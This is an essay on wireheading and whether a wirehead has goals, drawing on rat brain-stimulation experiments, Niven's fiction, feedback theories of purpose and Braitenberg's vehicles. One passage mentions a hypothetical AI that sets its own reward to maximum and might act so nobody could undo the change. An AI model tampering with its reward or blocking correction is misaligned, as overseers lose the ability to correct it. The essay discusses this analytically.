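# Does a wirehead have goals? Wireheading and what it means to be goal-directed

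## What a wirehead is and why its goals are in doubt

A wirehead is a being whose reward or pleasure system is stimulated directly instead of by the events that normally trigger it. In the original science-fiction version, the stimulation is an electric current running into the brain. The word now also covers other ways of getting the same result, such as a computer program tampering with its own score. AISafety.info explains the idea by imagining that an agent (anything that acts) has a counter in its head that determines how satisfied it is with its situation. The counter normally rises when the agent gets something it was after, but in a wirehead something raises the counter directly.

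The counter stands for the reward signal, the quantity inside an agent or delivered to it that scores how well the agent is doing and drives its learning or choices. This signal is activity in certain brain circuits in an animal, and a number in many AI systems.

It is hard to say whether a wirehead has goals. A rat that works for hours to get electric current into its brain seems to want something badly. But AISafety.info describes the wireheaded agent as very satisfied even though its "goals" have not been achieved, and the quotation marks are fair. The agent has failed if its goals are the things that used to raise the counter, but it has succeeded if its goal is a high counter. And if the counter now reads full whatever happens, it is not obvious that the agent is pursuing anything.

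### The discovery

The experiments behind the idea began with a misplaced electrode. In 1953 the psychologist James Olds joined Donald Hebb's laboratory at McGill University, where a graduate student, Peter Milner, taught him to implant electrodes in rats. Olds meant to study a part of the midbrain that controls sleep. According to *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999), the electrode in one rat missed and landed in a different nerve pathway. Olds gave this rat a mild brain shock whenever it went to one corner of a large box, and the rat kept going back there. By the next day he could steer it to almost any spot by rewarding each step in the right direction with a little current. After 24 hours without food, the rat went into a T-shaped runway with mash at the end of both arms and current available halfway down the right one. It learned to go to the halfway point and stopped there every time, without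 reaching the food.

Olds and Milner (1954) announced the finding in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*. In the famous version of the experiment, the rat is alone with a lever that switches on the current. The first rat to try it pressed about once every five seconds. When the experimenter cut the current after half an hour, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. Rats with electrodes in other places pressed far more often. In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) reported rates as high as 7,000 presses an hour. One rat kept up more than 2,000 an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate.

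The result was hard to reconcile with the theory that had long dominated psychology, which held that a reward is only the reduction of a drive. On that theory, hunger is a kind of massive stimulation that the animal works to reduce, and food is rewarding because it reduces that stimulation. The rats worked for the current even though it added stimulation and repaired no deficit, so it was unclear from the start what their behaviour was for.

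A hungry rat will pass up food for brain stimulation, but the early experiments do not support the claim that it will always do so until it dies. The laboratory record is milder than the popular story, repeated by AISafety.info, in which some of the rats pressed until they died of hunger or thirst. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (Pallikaras and Shizgal, 2022) describes rats that may press for a day or more until they drop from exhaustion. Reports of "self-starvation" do exist, but *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* (Furlanetti, Döbrössy and colleagues, 2015) points out that they came from experiments with a complicated schedule of food deprivation, and that later experimenters got similar results using other novel stresses in place of brain stimulation.

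### The word

Larry Niven's novella "The Organleggers" puts a human being in the rat's place. It appeared in the magazine *Galaxy* in January 1969 and was later retitled "Death by Ecstasy", according to SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025). In 2123, the police find a former asteroid miner, Owen Jennison, starved to death in an armchair, grinning. In the extract from the opening chapter on AbeBooks' page for *Death by Ecstasy*, a cord runs from a small black cylinder in the top of Jennison's head to a wall socket. The narrator identifies the cylinder as a droud, "a current addict's transformer".

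The narrator of this story says "current addict", and the usual claim that Niven coined "wirehead" in it seems to be wrong by a few years. In a message-board thread, *Origin of "Wirehead"?*, a reader who skimmed the novella found the idea but not the word, then found the word in "The Defenseless Dead", a 1973 story about the same detective. Another contributor credits William Burroughs's *Naked Lunch* (1959) without citing a passage. One reader's skim is weak evidence, but nobody else in the thread describes checking the texts.

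### From a meal to a wire

A series of cases suggests that Jennison's case, though it looks bizarre, is related to ordinary wanting. In each successive case, the thing pursued is closer to the signal that marks success.

When a hungry person eats bread, it supplies the energy their body needs, and the taste and the feeling of fullness are fairly good evidence that it has. The reward signal rises, and the person learns to go back to the baker. The energy, the bread, the taste and the signal all come together, so nobody has to ask which of them the person wanted.

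Sweetness normally comes with sugar, but a calorie-free sweetener produces the taste without the energy. Someone who drinks it may know this and want the taste for its own sake. They still have to go and get a real drink, though.

The next case is a life in a simulated world, as in the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment of the experience machine. The machine gives all the senses false input. The inhabitant seems to write novels and make friends, but these novels and friends don't exist outside the machine. Much ordinary goal pursuit survives inside, since the inhabitant can still plan, fail and try a different way. In that respect the inhabitant resembles the person eating bread more than the soda drinker does, so the order of the series is only rough. The cases are ordered by distance from the world, and the simulation is further from it than the soda is.

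The current the rat gets by pressing the lever does not look or taste like anything it might come across in nature. Olds suggested that the current excites cells that normally carry the effects of rewards such as food and sex, which would mean it produces those effects without the rewards themselves. Later work complicated the picture. Thompson reports that in 1971 Olds and two colleagues used much finer electrodes and found places in the hypothalamus where stimulation brought on only eating, others where it brought on only drinking, and a fairly wide region where it produced only self-stimulation. Unlike the sweetener, which imitates sugar, the current at these last sites does not seem to imitate anything in particular, though the rat still has to do something to get it.

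If an experimenter removes the lever but leaves the current on, the signal stays high and the animal's behaviour no longer affects its score.

A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent that follows such a rule chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the numbers for the action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose the agent edits itself so that anything will satisfy it. It has in effect swapped its old utility function for one that assigns the same number, say 100, to every outcome. Since the probabilities of an action's outcomes add up to one, the expected utility of every action is also 100, and the agent has no reason under this function to choose one action over another. The person under constant current might still rank outcomes, and might prefer,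 if asked, that the house not burn down, but the self-edited person no longer ranks outcomes at all. The self-edited person also need not feel great pleasure, and might feel quite flat.

In this sense, wireheading is the limiting case of goal pursuit, reached as the gap between the thing pursued and the mark of success closes. Since no step toward it is very large, anyone who thinks the person eating bread has a goal and the rat at the lever has none needs to say at which step the goal disappeared. If the goal survives every step, there must be an account of what the self-edited agent is trying to do.

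### Current that must be earned and current that is free

The word "wirehead" is used for two kinds of creature that differ in many ways. A self-stimulating wirehead must act to get each stimulation, like the rat at the lever. A constantly stimulated wirehead receives current without interruption, whatever it does. Jennison, plugged into the wall, is constantly stimulated, and the central mystery of Niven's story is how this happened. As SFF Remembrance describes it, either Jennison chose this death or somebody else forced the addiction on Jennison and made escape impossible. If somebody else did it, Jennison may never have sought the current at all, even though the body in the armchair would look the same.

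The difference matters because self-stimulation can have a target, meaning a state of affairs that the behaviour tends to bring about or maintain, whether or not anything in the creature represents that state. The target can be fairly exact. Stein and Ray (1959) gave rats two levers. Pressing either one delivered a brief train of pulses, but one lever also raised the current slightly and the other lowered it. By switching levers now and then, each of two rats kept the current within fairly narrow bounds over a session of several hours. Their target was a range of current rather than the most they could get. A wirehead whose current is fixed may twitch, wander or eat, but nothing it does brings about the stimulation or keeps it going.

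Constant stimulation has also been tried outside fiction, with less dramatic results. Furlanetti and colleagues ran current continuously for three to six weeks into both sides of the medial forebrain bundle, a thick tract of fibres central to the brain's reward system, in twelve rats. The animals explored more at first. They ate about a quarter less for up to 20 days and lost 4 to 6 percent of their weight, then gained it back with the current still running. Tests of anxiety and despair before and after the stimulation showed no effect. The experiment is good evidence that steady current in a reward pathway need not eliminate the rest of an animal's behaviour. But the researchers had set the current just below the level that made each rat hyperactive or sent it turning in circles, and nobody knows what it felt like, so the experiment is weak evidence about a creature whose reward signal is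 at its maximum, which is the case philosophers usually have in mind.

Surgeons have tried the same kind of stimulation in people with severe depression, usually continuously, hoping for almost the reverse of what Niven imagined. Depression can make urgent goals less compelling, and Pallikaras and Shizgal ask whether stimulation might partly reverse this. Small groups of patients have improved, although long randomised trials have not yet shown a clear difference from sham treatment. Stimulation that an animal has not worked for can also make it seek more. In one experiment that Pallikaras and Shizgal describe, thirsty rats received some of this unearned stimulation and then chose between water and more stimulation. They chose stimulation when the choice came straight afterwards, but water when it came after a long delay.

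### Three questions in one

"Does a wirehead have goals?" could mean "Is the stimulation itself a goal for the wirehead?" For the rat at the lever, the answer depends partly on what guides the pressing. Two rats could press at the same rate for different reasons. One might follow a heuristic, a fixed rule that links a situation to a response without working out the consequences, such as pressing the lever whenever it is in reach. The other might use a world model, an inner means of predicting what will happen, including the effects of its own actions, and press because it expects the current to follow. Watching them press will not show which rat is which, though other tests might.

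A constantly stimulated wirehead doesn't have to press anything to get its stimulation, so there is no pressing to explain, but it may still act to protect the supply. AISafety.info considers an AI that has set its own reward to the maximum. The AI might just stop doing anything, which could be harmless, or, if it is powerful, it might take steps to make sure nobody could undo the change. Its recorded reward would be the same in both cases.

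A separate question is whether the wirehead still cares about what it wanted before. Caring here means more than a momentary pull or enjoyment. It is a lasting commitment that guides one's plans and that one would resist losing. *FDA Considers Approving Droud?* (Akin, 2005) describes how Louis Wu, another of Niven's characters, fits a droud with a timer so complicated that he cannot simply switch the current back on, which leaves him some time to eat between sessions. Wu is a wirehead by any definition, yet he has arranged the habit around something else. Jennison's apartment shows no such arrangement, but if someone else put Jennison there, the lack of one is not evidence of what Jennison cared about.

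Last, a wirehead might or might not care about having goals at all. A person can lose interest in everything and still mind the loss. A depressed patient who agrees to brain surgery in the hope of wanting things again is in roughly that position. The self-edited agent is satisfied with anything, so it would be just as satisfied with having no goals.

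## Goals as a pattern in behaviour: correcting errors and reaching the same end

One family of theories treats goal-directedness as an observable pattern in behaviour. On this view, a system is goal-directed if it keeps heading for the same result when something pushes it off course, or when it starts from somewhere else. A homing missile does this without needing a mind, and so does a kidney that keeps the blood's water content steady. We can therefore judge whether the rat at the lever has a goal without knowing what goes on in its mind, which we would need to know if a goal had to be a conscious aim.

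### Steering by error

The best-known version of the theory came out of wartime engineering. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between the present state of affairs and an intended one. Wiener and Bigelow joined the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth in applying the idea to animals and people as well as machines.

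In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) classify the behaviour of any object, whatever it is made of, by what an observer can see from outside. Behaviour is any change in an object relative to its surroundings. It is active if the object itself supplies the energy, so a thrown stone's behaviour is passive. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with some other object or event. A torpedo that homes in on a ship meets this definition. A clock does not, even though people make clocks for a purpose, because its hands are not heading for any final condition. The phrase "may be interpreted" leaves it unclear whether the goal belongs to the torpedo or to the observer's description of it, and Rosenblueth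 and his colleagues concede that their definition is vague.

They propose that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, in which the size of a thing's present error controls what it does next, and the correction works against the error. Positive feedback instead adds to whatever is already happening. *The Engineering of Purpose* gives the example of a microphone so close to its loudspeaker that it picks up the amplified sound and sends it round again until the system howls.

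A thermostat is the standard example of negative feedback. Suppose one that controls both heating and cooling is set to 20°C, and every ten minutes it closes half the gap between the room's temperature and the setting. The room otherwise neither gains nor loses heat. It starts at 16°C, so the gap is 4 degrees and the heating adds 2. At 18°C the heating adds 1, and at 19°C it adds half a degree, which brings the room to 19.5°C. Then someone briefly opens a window and the temperature drops to 15.5°C. The thermostat needs no information about the window to correct this. The gap is now 4.5 degrees, so the heating adds 2.25 and the room starts to warm towards 20°C again.

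The same arrangement fails if it overreacts. If the thermostat corrects by two and a half times the gap, a room at 16°C jumps to 26°C, falls to 11°C and then rises to 33.5°C. In general, if each correction is *k* times the gap, the new gap is (1 − *k*) times the old one. The gap shrinks as long as *k* is between 0 and 2, but above 2 it grows and changes sign each time. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a light-seeking machine with this fault, of the general kind that Valentino Braitenberg later made famous. It chases a moving light, overshoots, swings back even further and misses it. They compare it to a patient with disease of the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth, until the water spills.

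Their table of behaviours includes purposeful behaviour without feedback, which is an awkward case. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for information about the frog's movements to alter the strike. They resolve this by requiring signals from the goal to direct the behaviour at some time, though not necessarily while it is under way. The snake has to detect the frog before it strikes. They also separate behaviour that only follows its object, like an amoeba's, from behaviour that predicts, like that of a cat running toward where a mouse is going to be.

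### Taylor's objections and the car

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) argued that these definitions were far too broad. He pointed out that if behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, a still object "behaves" whenever the things around it move. The 1943 paper never defines "correlation", and Taylor took it to mean only that two things stand in some relation. On that reading, the definition of a goal is very weak, since a stone that rolls to a halt also ends up in a definite relation to the tree beside it. He doubted, too, that anyone could pick out the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

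Another objection is that people search for things that do not exist, such as the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone, and a nonexistent object cannot send back signals to guide the search. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, credit this objection to the philosopher Israel Scheffler, who made it in 1959. A defender of feedback can reply that the alchemist gets signals from failed experiments and unhelpful books, and corrects course in response. But these count as failures only by comparison with the alchemist's idea of the stone. That idea then guides the search in place of signals from the goal, so a theory that was supposed to need no mind now needs something that represents the stone.

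Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor in the same year with *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, remarking that he emphatically objected to almost everything in the original paper. Their most memorable example, which *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, is a car following a man along a road in order to run him down. When the man dodges left, the car goes left whether it is steered by a human driver or by mechanical sense organs and controls, and they ask what important difference replacing the driver would make to the analysis.

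The car is good evidence that the pattern can be the same with or without a driver, but weaker evidence that the driver adds nothing. If the man hides in a house, a simple tracking machine may lose him and stop, while the driver may come back the next day. But that is another difference in behaviour, and a better machine could copy it.

The same reply bears on Taylor's worry about human purposes. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, takes from that worry the case of a weapon whose workings direct it at innocent victims, contrary to its designer's intention. If the weapon is directed at those victims, its directedness cannot come from the designer's purpose. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, is not persuaded by this kind of theory and argues that a goal must originate in the agent that has it. A thermostat holds a room at 20°C because somebody chose that setting, whereas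 an animal's efforts to grow and survive are its own. Self-stimulation does not fit neatly into either category. An experimenter supplied the electrode and the lever, but the rat presses the lever, and nobody chose a setting for it.

### Persistence and plasticity

Later theorists, most influentially Gerd Sommerhoff (1950) and the philosopher Ernest Nagel (1961, 1979), kept the idea of a visible pattern but described it more generally. Plasticity and persistence became central to the theory. In Tugby's summary, a system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances, within a certain range, that would otherwise prevent the outcome. A falcon heads for its prey from anywhere in a field and changes course if the prey moves. The human body stays at about 37°C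 in both warm and cold weather. These definitions do not refer to goals or minds, because their supporters hoped to explain goals in terms of ordinary causes. A system's history is also irrelevant, so a missile that came together by accident would be as goal-directed as one from a factory.

Lee and McShea turn both properties into numbers. For persistence, they count an entity's moves, *N*, and the moves that bring it closer to its target, *G*. Something that moves at random also gets closer some of the time, so they subtract *R*, the share of good moves to expect from chance alone, and rescale the result so that a perfect record scores 1:

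P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

On an open line, where chance sends half of all moves the right way, *R* is 0.5. An entity that makes 52 of 100 moves toward its target therefore scores (0.52 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.04. That is roughly the persistence found in *E. coli* bacteria swimming up a gradient of an attractive chemical. A bacterium swims straight for a while, tumbles to face a random direction and swims again. Its straight runs last longer when the concentration is rising, and this small bias is enough to carry it up the gradient eventually.

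To measure plasticity, Lee and McShea plot the length of an entity's path against its starting distance from the target, fit a straight line and divide 1 by the slope. An entity that always went directly to its target would score 1, because its path would lengthen by one unit for every extra unit of starting distance. The bacteria scored 0.71 for one finishing line and 0.50 for another further up the gradient. Lee and McShea also asked a human volunteer to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate by moving one fingertip along the lines of a grid. Over 40 runs, the volunteer scored 0.18 for plasticity. The volunteer's persistence was much higher than the bacteria's, between 0.08 and 0.47 at moderate distances from the source and highest within about ten centimetres, where the finger could feel the heat.

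Lee and McShea warn against ranking bacteria and people by these figures, because the two tasks had so little in common. But they draw two conclusions about goal-directedness. The first is that it comes in degrees. The second is that it has at least two components, and a system can have one without much of the other, since the bacteria were plastic without being very persistent and the volunteer was the reverse. The second conclusion is harder to accept. The plasticity figure for the bacteria leaves out every bacterium that failed to reach the line in time, and with such different tasks the contrast could be due as much to the apparatus as to the concept. Any such score is also limited in what it can establish, because somebody has to name the target before the counting starts. Lee and McShea chose the first finishing line arbitrarily, and they say their numbers can't be used to decide whether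 a system is goal-directed in the first place.

McShea has also proposed that the pattern arises because a goal-directed entity moves within a larger field, which comprises all the external conditions that steer it. The field is the chemical gradient for the bacterium, and the shape of the wall for a person groping for a light switch in the dark. This explains both persistence and plasticity, because the field is present wherever the entity starts and wherever a disturbance sends it.

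A feedback account explains a homing torpedo by its sensors and rudder, while McShea's field account explains it by the sound spreading out from the ship. The torpedo needs both, so the disagreement is partly one of emphasis. But the field account makes it easier to notice that a field gives no direction if it is the same everywhere. If the attractive chemical were spread evenly through the water, even a bacterium whose machinery worked perfectly would have no particular direction to swim in.

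### The ball in the bowl

A ball released anywhere on the rim of a bowl ends up at the bottom. If someone pushes it partway up the side, it rolls back. By the definitions above, it looks both plastic and persistent, yet few people would say it has a goal. Near the bottom of a smooth bowl, the force pushing the ball back toward the lowest point is proportional to its distance from that point, much as the thermostat's correction was proportional to the gap. So the mathematics of error correction doesn't distinguish the ball from the thermostat.

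The 1943 classification excludes the ball because the ball is passive and supplies none of the energy for its own movement. Nagel excluded it because, unlike the thermostat, it has no internal mechanism made of parts that respond to one another. In the thermostat, a change in the thermometer leads to a change in the heater. If someone cut the wire between them, both would still work, but the room would drift away from 20°C.

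We could also say that the ball is goal-directed to a very small degree. This fits Lee and McShea's first conclusion, but their measure of persistence does not reliably give the ball a low score. An ordinary ball scores badly because it rolls past the bottom and up the other side, so nearly half of its movement is in the wrong direction. In a bowl of thick honey, it would sink slowly to the lowest point without ever moving away from it, and would score a perfect 1, compared with the bacterium's 0.04. If the ball deserves a low rank, that must be because it can recover from so few kinds of disturbance; a pebble in its path, for example, stops it permanently.

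A rat differs from the ball much more than the thermostat does, because it supplies its own energy and its eyes, brain and paws respond to one another. Saying that the lever-pressing rat has a goal therefore doesn't commit us to saying that a ball has one, though there may be other objections to the claim.

### Goals that are never reached

The light-chasing machine that overshoots never hits its light, and many people never achieve their goals. This is a problem for a theory that identifies a system's goals by the ends it reaches. Tugby asks how a system that never achieves its goal differs from a system with no goal.

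Scheffler describes a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The crouching is consistent with the cat wanting a mouse, but equally consistent with it wanting a bird. The obvious way to distinguish the two is to ask what the cat would do in other circumstances. If a mouse had come out, the cat would have chased and caught it, and this is true even if no mouse ever comes.

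Tugby thinks this repair offers the best hope of explaining goals in terms of ordinary causes, but shows that it is hard to get right. Suppose the cat's owner would have put down some salmon at the very moment a mouse appeared. The cat would have forgotten the mouse and eaten the salmon, so it is false that the cat would have caught the mouse, even though it was waiting for one. Requiring the cat to keep the relevant psychological and physical properties for long enough solves this problem, but it doesn't help with a hunting bird whose prey casts strange shadows that disorient it. The bird keeps all of its own properties and still misses. The account also counts too many things as goals, because the cat would have gone for a bowl of cream if one had appeared, although it was not waiting for cream. Adding "unless there is an obstacle" doesn't help unless someone can say what an obstacle is.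 If an obstacle is anything that stops the cat from catching the mouse, then the theory amounts to the claim that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it, which is true of anything, whether or not it has that goal.

From the 1990s on, philosophers had a very similar argument about dispositions such as fragility. A glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Attempts to define fragility by what would happen if someone dropped the glass ran into the same kinds of counterexample. Some philosophers concluded that a disposition is a real feature of the glass, and that this feature is what makes statements about what would happen true. Tugby explores the same idea for goals. On this view, a goal-directed system has a certain complex kind of disposition, or "power", which it can exercise from many starting points and despite some obstacles. The crouching cat has this disposition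 all along, and a mouse would only give the cat an opportunity to exercise it.

This handles failure well, since a disposition need not always be in use. It is less helpful for finding out whether the cat is after a mouse or a bird, because the evidence is still the cat's crouching and what it does on other days. Tugby also mentions two unsolved difficulties. If the standard for complexity is low, most or all dispositions may be goal-directed, perhaps including the fragility of the glass. It is also unclear whether the account covers goals that are impossible to achieve. If it does not, Scheffler's problem about the alchemist remains largely unsolved.

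### Does the pattern explain anything?

Biologists and philosophers have recently debated whether it is useful to apply such ideas to all living things. *Biological agency* (DiFrisco and Gawne, *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, 2025) disputes the claim that all organisms have agency, even those without a nervous system. Defenders of the claim define agency as a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity, and some have said that neither bodily mechanisms nor natural selection can explain it. DiFrisco and Gawne find this view unsound in theory and unsupported by current biology. They add that the capacity for goal-directed behaviour does not itself explain anything. Someone who already knows how a bacterium runs and tumbles seems to learn little from hearing that it reached the sugar because it is goal-directed. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), DiFrisco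 also worries that because agency is a psychological concept, extending it to all life risks attributing a hidden self-awareness to every organism.

In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025, *Biological Theory*) defend goal-directedness as a real phenomenon. They separate being goal-directed from having a goal. They argue that a system can be goal-directed whether or not it has anything like a desire or an intention, and that experiments should determine which mechanism is responsible in each case. They treat the ability to make mistakes as the telling sign of goal-directedness. Blood should clot when a vessel is injured, for example, but it can clot too late, or inside a healthy artery. Platelets start a clot in response to what Hill and colleagues call a marker, rather than by detecting the injury itself. The marker is a short sequence of amino acids on the protein collagen,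 to which an injury reliably exposes the platelets. A system that responds to markers can go wrong when a marker appears without the thing it normally indicates.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. DiFrisco and Gawne deny that goal-directedness is an explanation, while Hill and colleagues treat it as something to be explained. They seem likely to disagree over the word "mistake". A sceptic could say that a clot in a healthy artery is harmful but not a mistake, and that natural selection explains why most clots are not harmful. The sceptic would still accept the observable pattern and would reject only the suggestion that the blood ought to have done something else.

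### The two wireheads

The rat at the lever fits the pattern quite well. The clearest case is Stein and Ray's pair of rats, which kept the current within bounds by switching levers. This is negative feedback that regulates current instead of temperature. Lee and McShea's formula would apply to it directly, with each press counted as a move along a scale of current.

The more famous arrangement, with one lever and a fixed current, is a poorer test. The first rat pressed the lever about seven times after it lost the current, which shows some persistence, but not much. It had no second way of getting the current, so nobody could see whether it would have taken one. Olds's earlier rat gives better evidence of plasticity, since it went wherever in the box it could get the current.

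Hill and colleagues' idea of a marker leads to a different conclusion about the rat's goal. If activity in the reward system normally indicates food or a mate, then current in the same place is a marker without the thing it marks, and a rat that passes up food to press the lever is making a mistake. Because the mistake is about food, the behaviour is still directed at food, just as a clot in a healthy artery is still directed at injuries. The feedback account says that the target is the current, because that is what the behaviour brings about and restores. The pattern of pressing is the same on both accounts, so it cannot show which is right. But a rat that gets all the current it wants has succeeded on the feedback account and failed on the marker account.

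A constantly stimulated wirehead has no deviations to correct. Suppose it makes 100 movements while the current runs. None of them brings it more current, and random movements wouldn't either, so *G* and *R* are both zero, and so is its persistence with respect to the current. If it sits still, *N* is zero as well and the formula is undefined. Its plasticity cannot be measured, because it always starts at the target. It is like McShea's bacterium in evenly mixed water, since the stimulation is the same wherever it goes.

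The zero applies only to the current, however. Furlanetti and colleagues' rats lost weight but regained it while the current was still running. This looks like persistence, and it suggests that a constantly stimulated animal can still have ordinary targets, even though the current is not one of them. The rats may have got used to the stimulation, but their weight still returned to its former level.

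Like a wirehead whose current is on, a thermostat set to 20°C has nothing to correct when the room is at exactly 20°C. People still say that it is regulating the temperature, because it would turn on the heating if the room cooled. The corresponding test for a wirehead is to cut the current and see what they do. If Owen Jennison had got up from the armchair and looked for another socket, that would suggest that he had been disposed to keep the current going. If he had stayed where he was, or made himself a meal, that would suggest that he had no such disposition and had only been receiving the current.

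Cutting the current may change what the test is trying to measure. If the current itself sustains the desire for more, switching it off removes the desire too, just as the salmon removed the cat's interest in the mouse. The wirehead would do nothing, and an observer would wrongly conclude that it had never been disposed to do anything. The opposite error could occur if the sudden loss were so unpleasant that it created a desire that was not there before. The first error is a serious risk because the thirsty rats that Pallikaras and Shizgal describe preferred stimulation to water only when the choice came soon after some unearned stimulation. A test would have to come very soon after the current stopped, and even then it would show what the animal wants just after stimulation, which may not be what it wants during it.

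If a wirehead is disposed to act if its current failed, but the current never stops, whether it has a goal depends on the version of the theory. Rosenblueth and colleagues use "purposeful" to describe active behaviour, so a wirehead that does nothing about its current is not behaving purposefully with respect to it, whatever it would do if the current failed. For Tugby, a disposition doesn't have to be exercised to be real, so the wirehead could be goal-directed for its whole life without ever acting on the disposition. Tugby's answer seems better for the thermostat, since nobody thinks a thermostat acquires its target only when the room gets cold. But it makes the goal a very slight thing, since two wireheads could live identical lives and differ only in what they would have done if the current had failed.

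Prediction can reveal the difference between a wirehead and an agent that has edited itself to assign 100 to every outcome. A wirehead that expects the current to fail might guard the socket or get a spare cord. It would then be acting for the sake of the current before there was any error to correct, like the cat running to where the mouse is going to be. The self-edited agent would do neither, because it has no reason to prevent or end a power cut. It therefore lacks even an unexercised disposition to protect or restore its own stimulation.

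## Braitenberg's vehicles: how much purpose can simple wiring produce?

Because we know what a thermostat or a torpedo is for, we easily see a goal in what it does. In *Vehicles: Experiments in Synthetic Psychology* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined machines with no particular purpose, small carts with sensors at the front and motors at the back. The simplest has one sensor and one motor, and Braitenberg adds parts chapter by chapter until the carts seem to have values, foresight and even optimism. Shalizi's 1997 review, *Hume on Wheels, or, One Must Imagine Frankenstein Happy*, quotes Braitenberg's stated aim to "let the problem of mind dissolve in your mind".

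If a cart with two wires has a goal, it is hard to deny that a rat pressing a lever has one too. Otherwise, looking purposeful is not enough, and the rat's behaviour needs some further feature to count as pursuing a goal.

### From one wire to a system of values

The carts are thought experiments with a basis in real machines. *Creating Believable, Emergent Behaviour in Virtual Agents, Using a ‘Synthetic Psychology’ Approach* (Rosenkind, 2015) traces the early designs to the robot "tortoises" that William Grey Walter built in the 1940s, which followed lights and found their way around obstacles with very few components.

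Vehicle 1 has a temperature sensor wired to a motor, which runs faster as the sensor gets warmer. The vehicle cannot steer, but friction and bumps push it off course, so it wanders, speeding up in warm places and slowing down in cool ones. Braitenberg expects an onlooker to call it "ALIVE", since nobody has seen dead matter move like that. The remark appears in *Braitenberg's "Vehicles"* (2001), a set of course notes from Brown University.

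Vehicle 2 has a sensor and a motor on each side, and a stronger reading again makes a motor run faster. Suppose the sensors respond to light and a lamp is ahead and to the left, so that the left sensor gets more light than the right. If each wire runs to the motor on its own side, the left wheel turns faster and the cart swings right, away from the lamp, and slows down as the light fades. Braitenberg calls this "fear". If the wires cross, the right wheel turns faster and the cart swings toward the lamp, speeding up until it hits it, which he calls "aggression". The two carts differ only in where the wires end, and both may run into a lamp that is directly ahead.

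In Vehicle 3, a stronger sensor reading slows the motor, so the motors have to run on their own in the dark. With uncrossed wires, the cart turns toward a lamp, slows and comes to rest facing it, which Braitenberg calls "love". With crossed wires, the cart also slows near a lamp but turns away from it. Ferworn (2017) writes in *New Perspectives on Intelligence* that it can come to rest facing away, but that the slightest disturbance makes it drift off again. Braitenberg calls this cart the "explorer", as if it liked the lamp but were looking for a better one.

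A more elaborate version, Vehicle 3c, has four pairs of sensors, each with its own wiring. Rosenkind's table of the designs matches the heat wiring to fear and the light wiring to aggression. The cart also "loves" organic matter and "explores" for oxygen. An onlooker would see it avoid hot places, ram light bulbs and linger where the surroundings are rich, then leave when supplies run low. Braitenberg remarks that one can't help admitting that this cart has values and even knowledge, though its "knowledge" that heat is bad consists of two wires.

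Vehicle 4 changes how motor speed depends on the sensor reading. In one form, speed rises with the reading up to a maximum and then falls. If the wires cross and the lamp is on the left, the left reading is stronger. In weak light, this makes the right wheel run faster, and the cart turns toward the lamp. When the light is strong enough that both readings are past the point of maximum speed, the right wheel runs slower, and the cart turns away. It may circle the lamp or shuttle between two lamps. In another form, a motor stays off until the reading reaches a threshold and then starts abruptly. Rosenkind describes such carts as seeming to ponder before they act, and Braitenberg uses the word "will", although the only thing that happens during the pause is that the reading rises.

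### Why guessing the wiring is harder than inventing it

Braitenberg drew a "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention" from these cases. It is much easier to invent a machine that behaves in a complex way than to work out a machine's internal structure from its behaviour. One reason, according to *Braitenberg's "Vehicles"*, is that many different mechanisms produce the same behaviour. An onlooker who infers the mechanism from the behaviour also tends to overestimate its complexity. For example, someone who has seen only Vehicle 3c's behaviour might suppose it contains a map, a memory of past burns and a list of priorities.

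A cart's behaviour may be hard to explain even with a complete wiring diagram. Scott Hotton and Jeff Yoshimi spent ten years on a book that works out the paths these carts can follow, including meanders and spirals. The mathematics took 250 pages, according to UC Merced's *Little Vehicles Drive Big Ideas About Intelligent Behavior* (2024).

The law also applies to the rat at the lever, whose pressing might come from just a heuristic. But it does not show that the rat's mechanism is simple, because elaborate behaviour can come from elaborate wiring as well as from the simple wiring in Braitenberg's examples.

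### Steering toward the light

The "love" vehicle is simple enough to work out in full. Let *v0* be the speed of each wheel in the dark, *sL* and *sR* the readings of the left and right sensors, *k* the amount by which each unit of reading slows a wheel, and *d* the distance between the wheels. Since each sensor slows the wheel on its own side, the wheel speeds are:

left wheel = v0 − k·sL

right wheel = v0 − k·sR

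The cart's forward speed is the average of the two, v0 − k(sL + sR)/2. It turns when one wheel outruns the other, at a rate equal to the difference in their speeds divided by the distance between them. Counting a turn to the left as positive:

turning rate = [(v0 − k·sR) − (v0 − k·sL)] / d = k(sL − sR) / d

The dark speed *v0* cancels out, so turning depends only on the difference between the readings. If the light is on the left, *sL* is larger than *sR*, so the rate is positive and the cart turns left; if the light is on the right, the rate is negative and the cart turns right. When the cart faces the light, the readings are equal and it drives straight. Its forward speed falls to zero when the average reading reaches *v0/k*. Gallio Lab's *Braitenberg Vehicle Evolution* uses similar equations to simulate how flies avoid heat, giving each wheel a constant speed plus terms for the two sensors.

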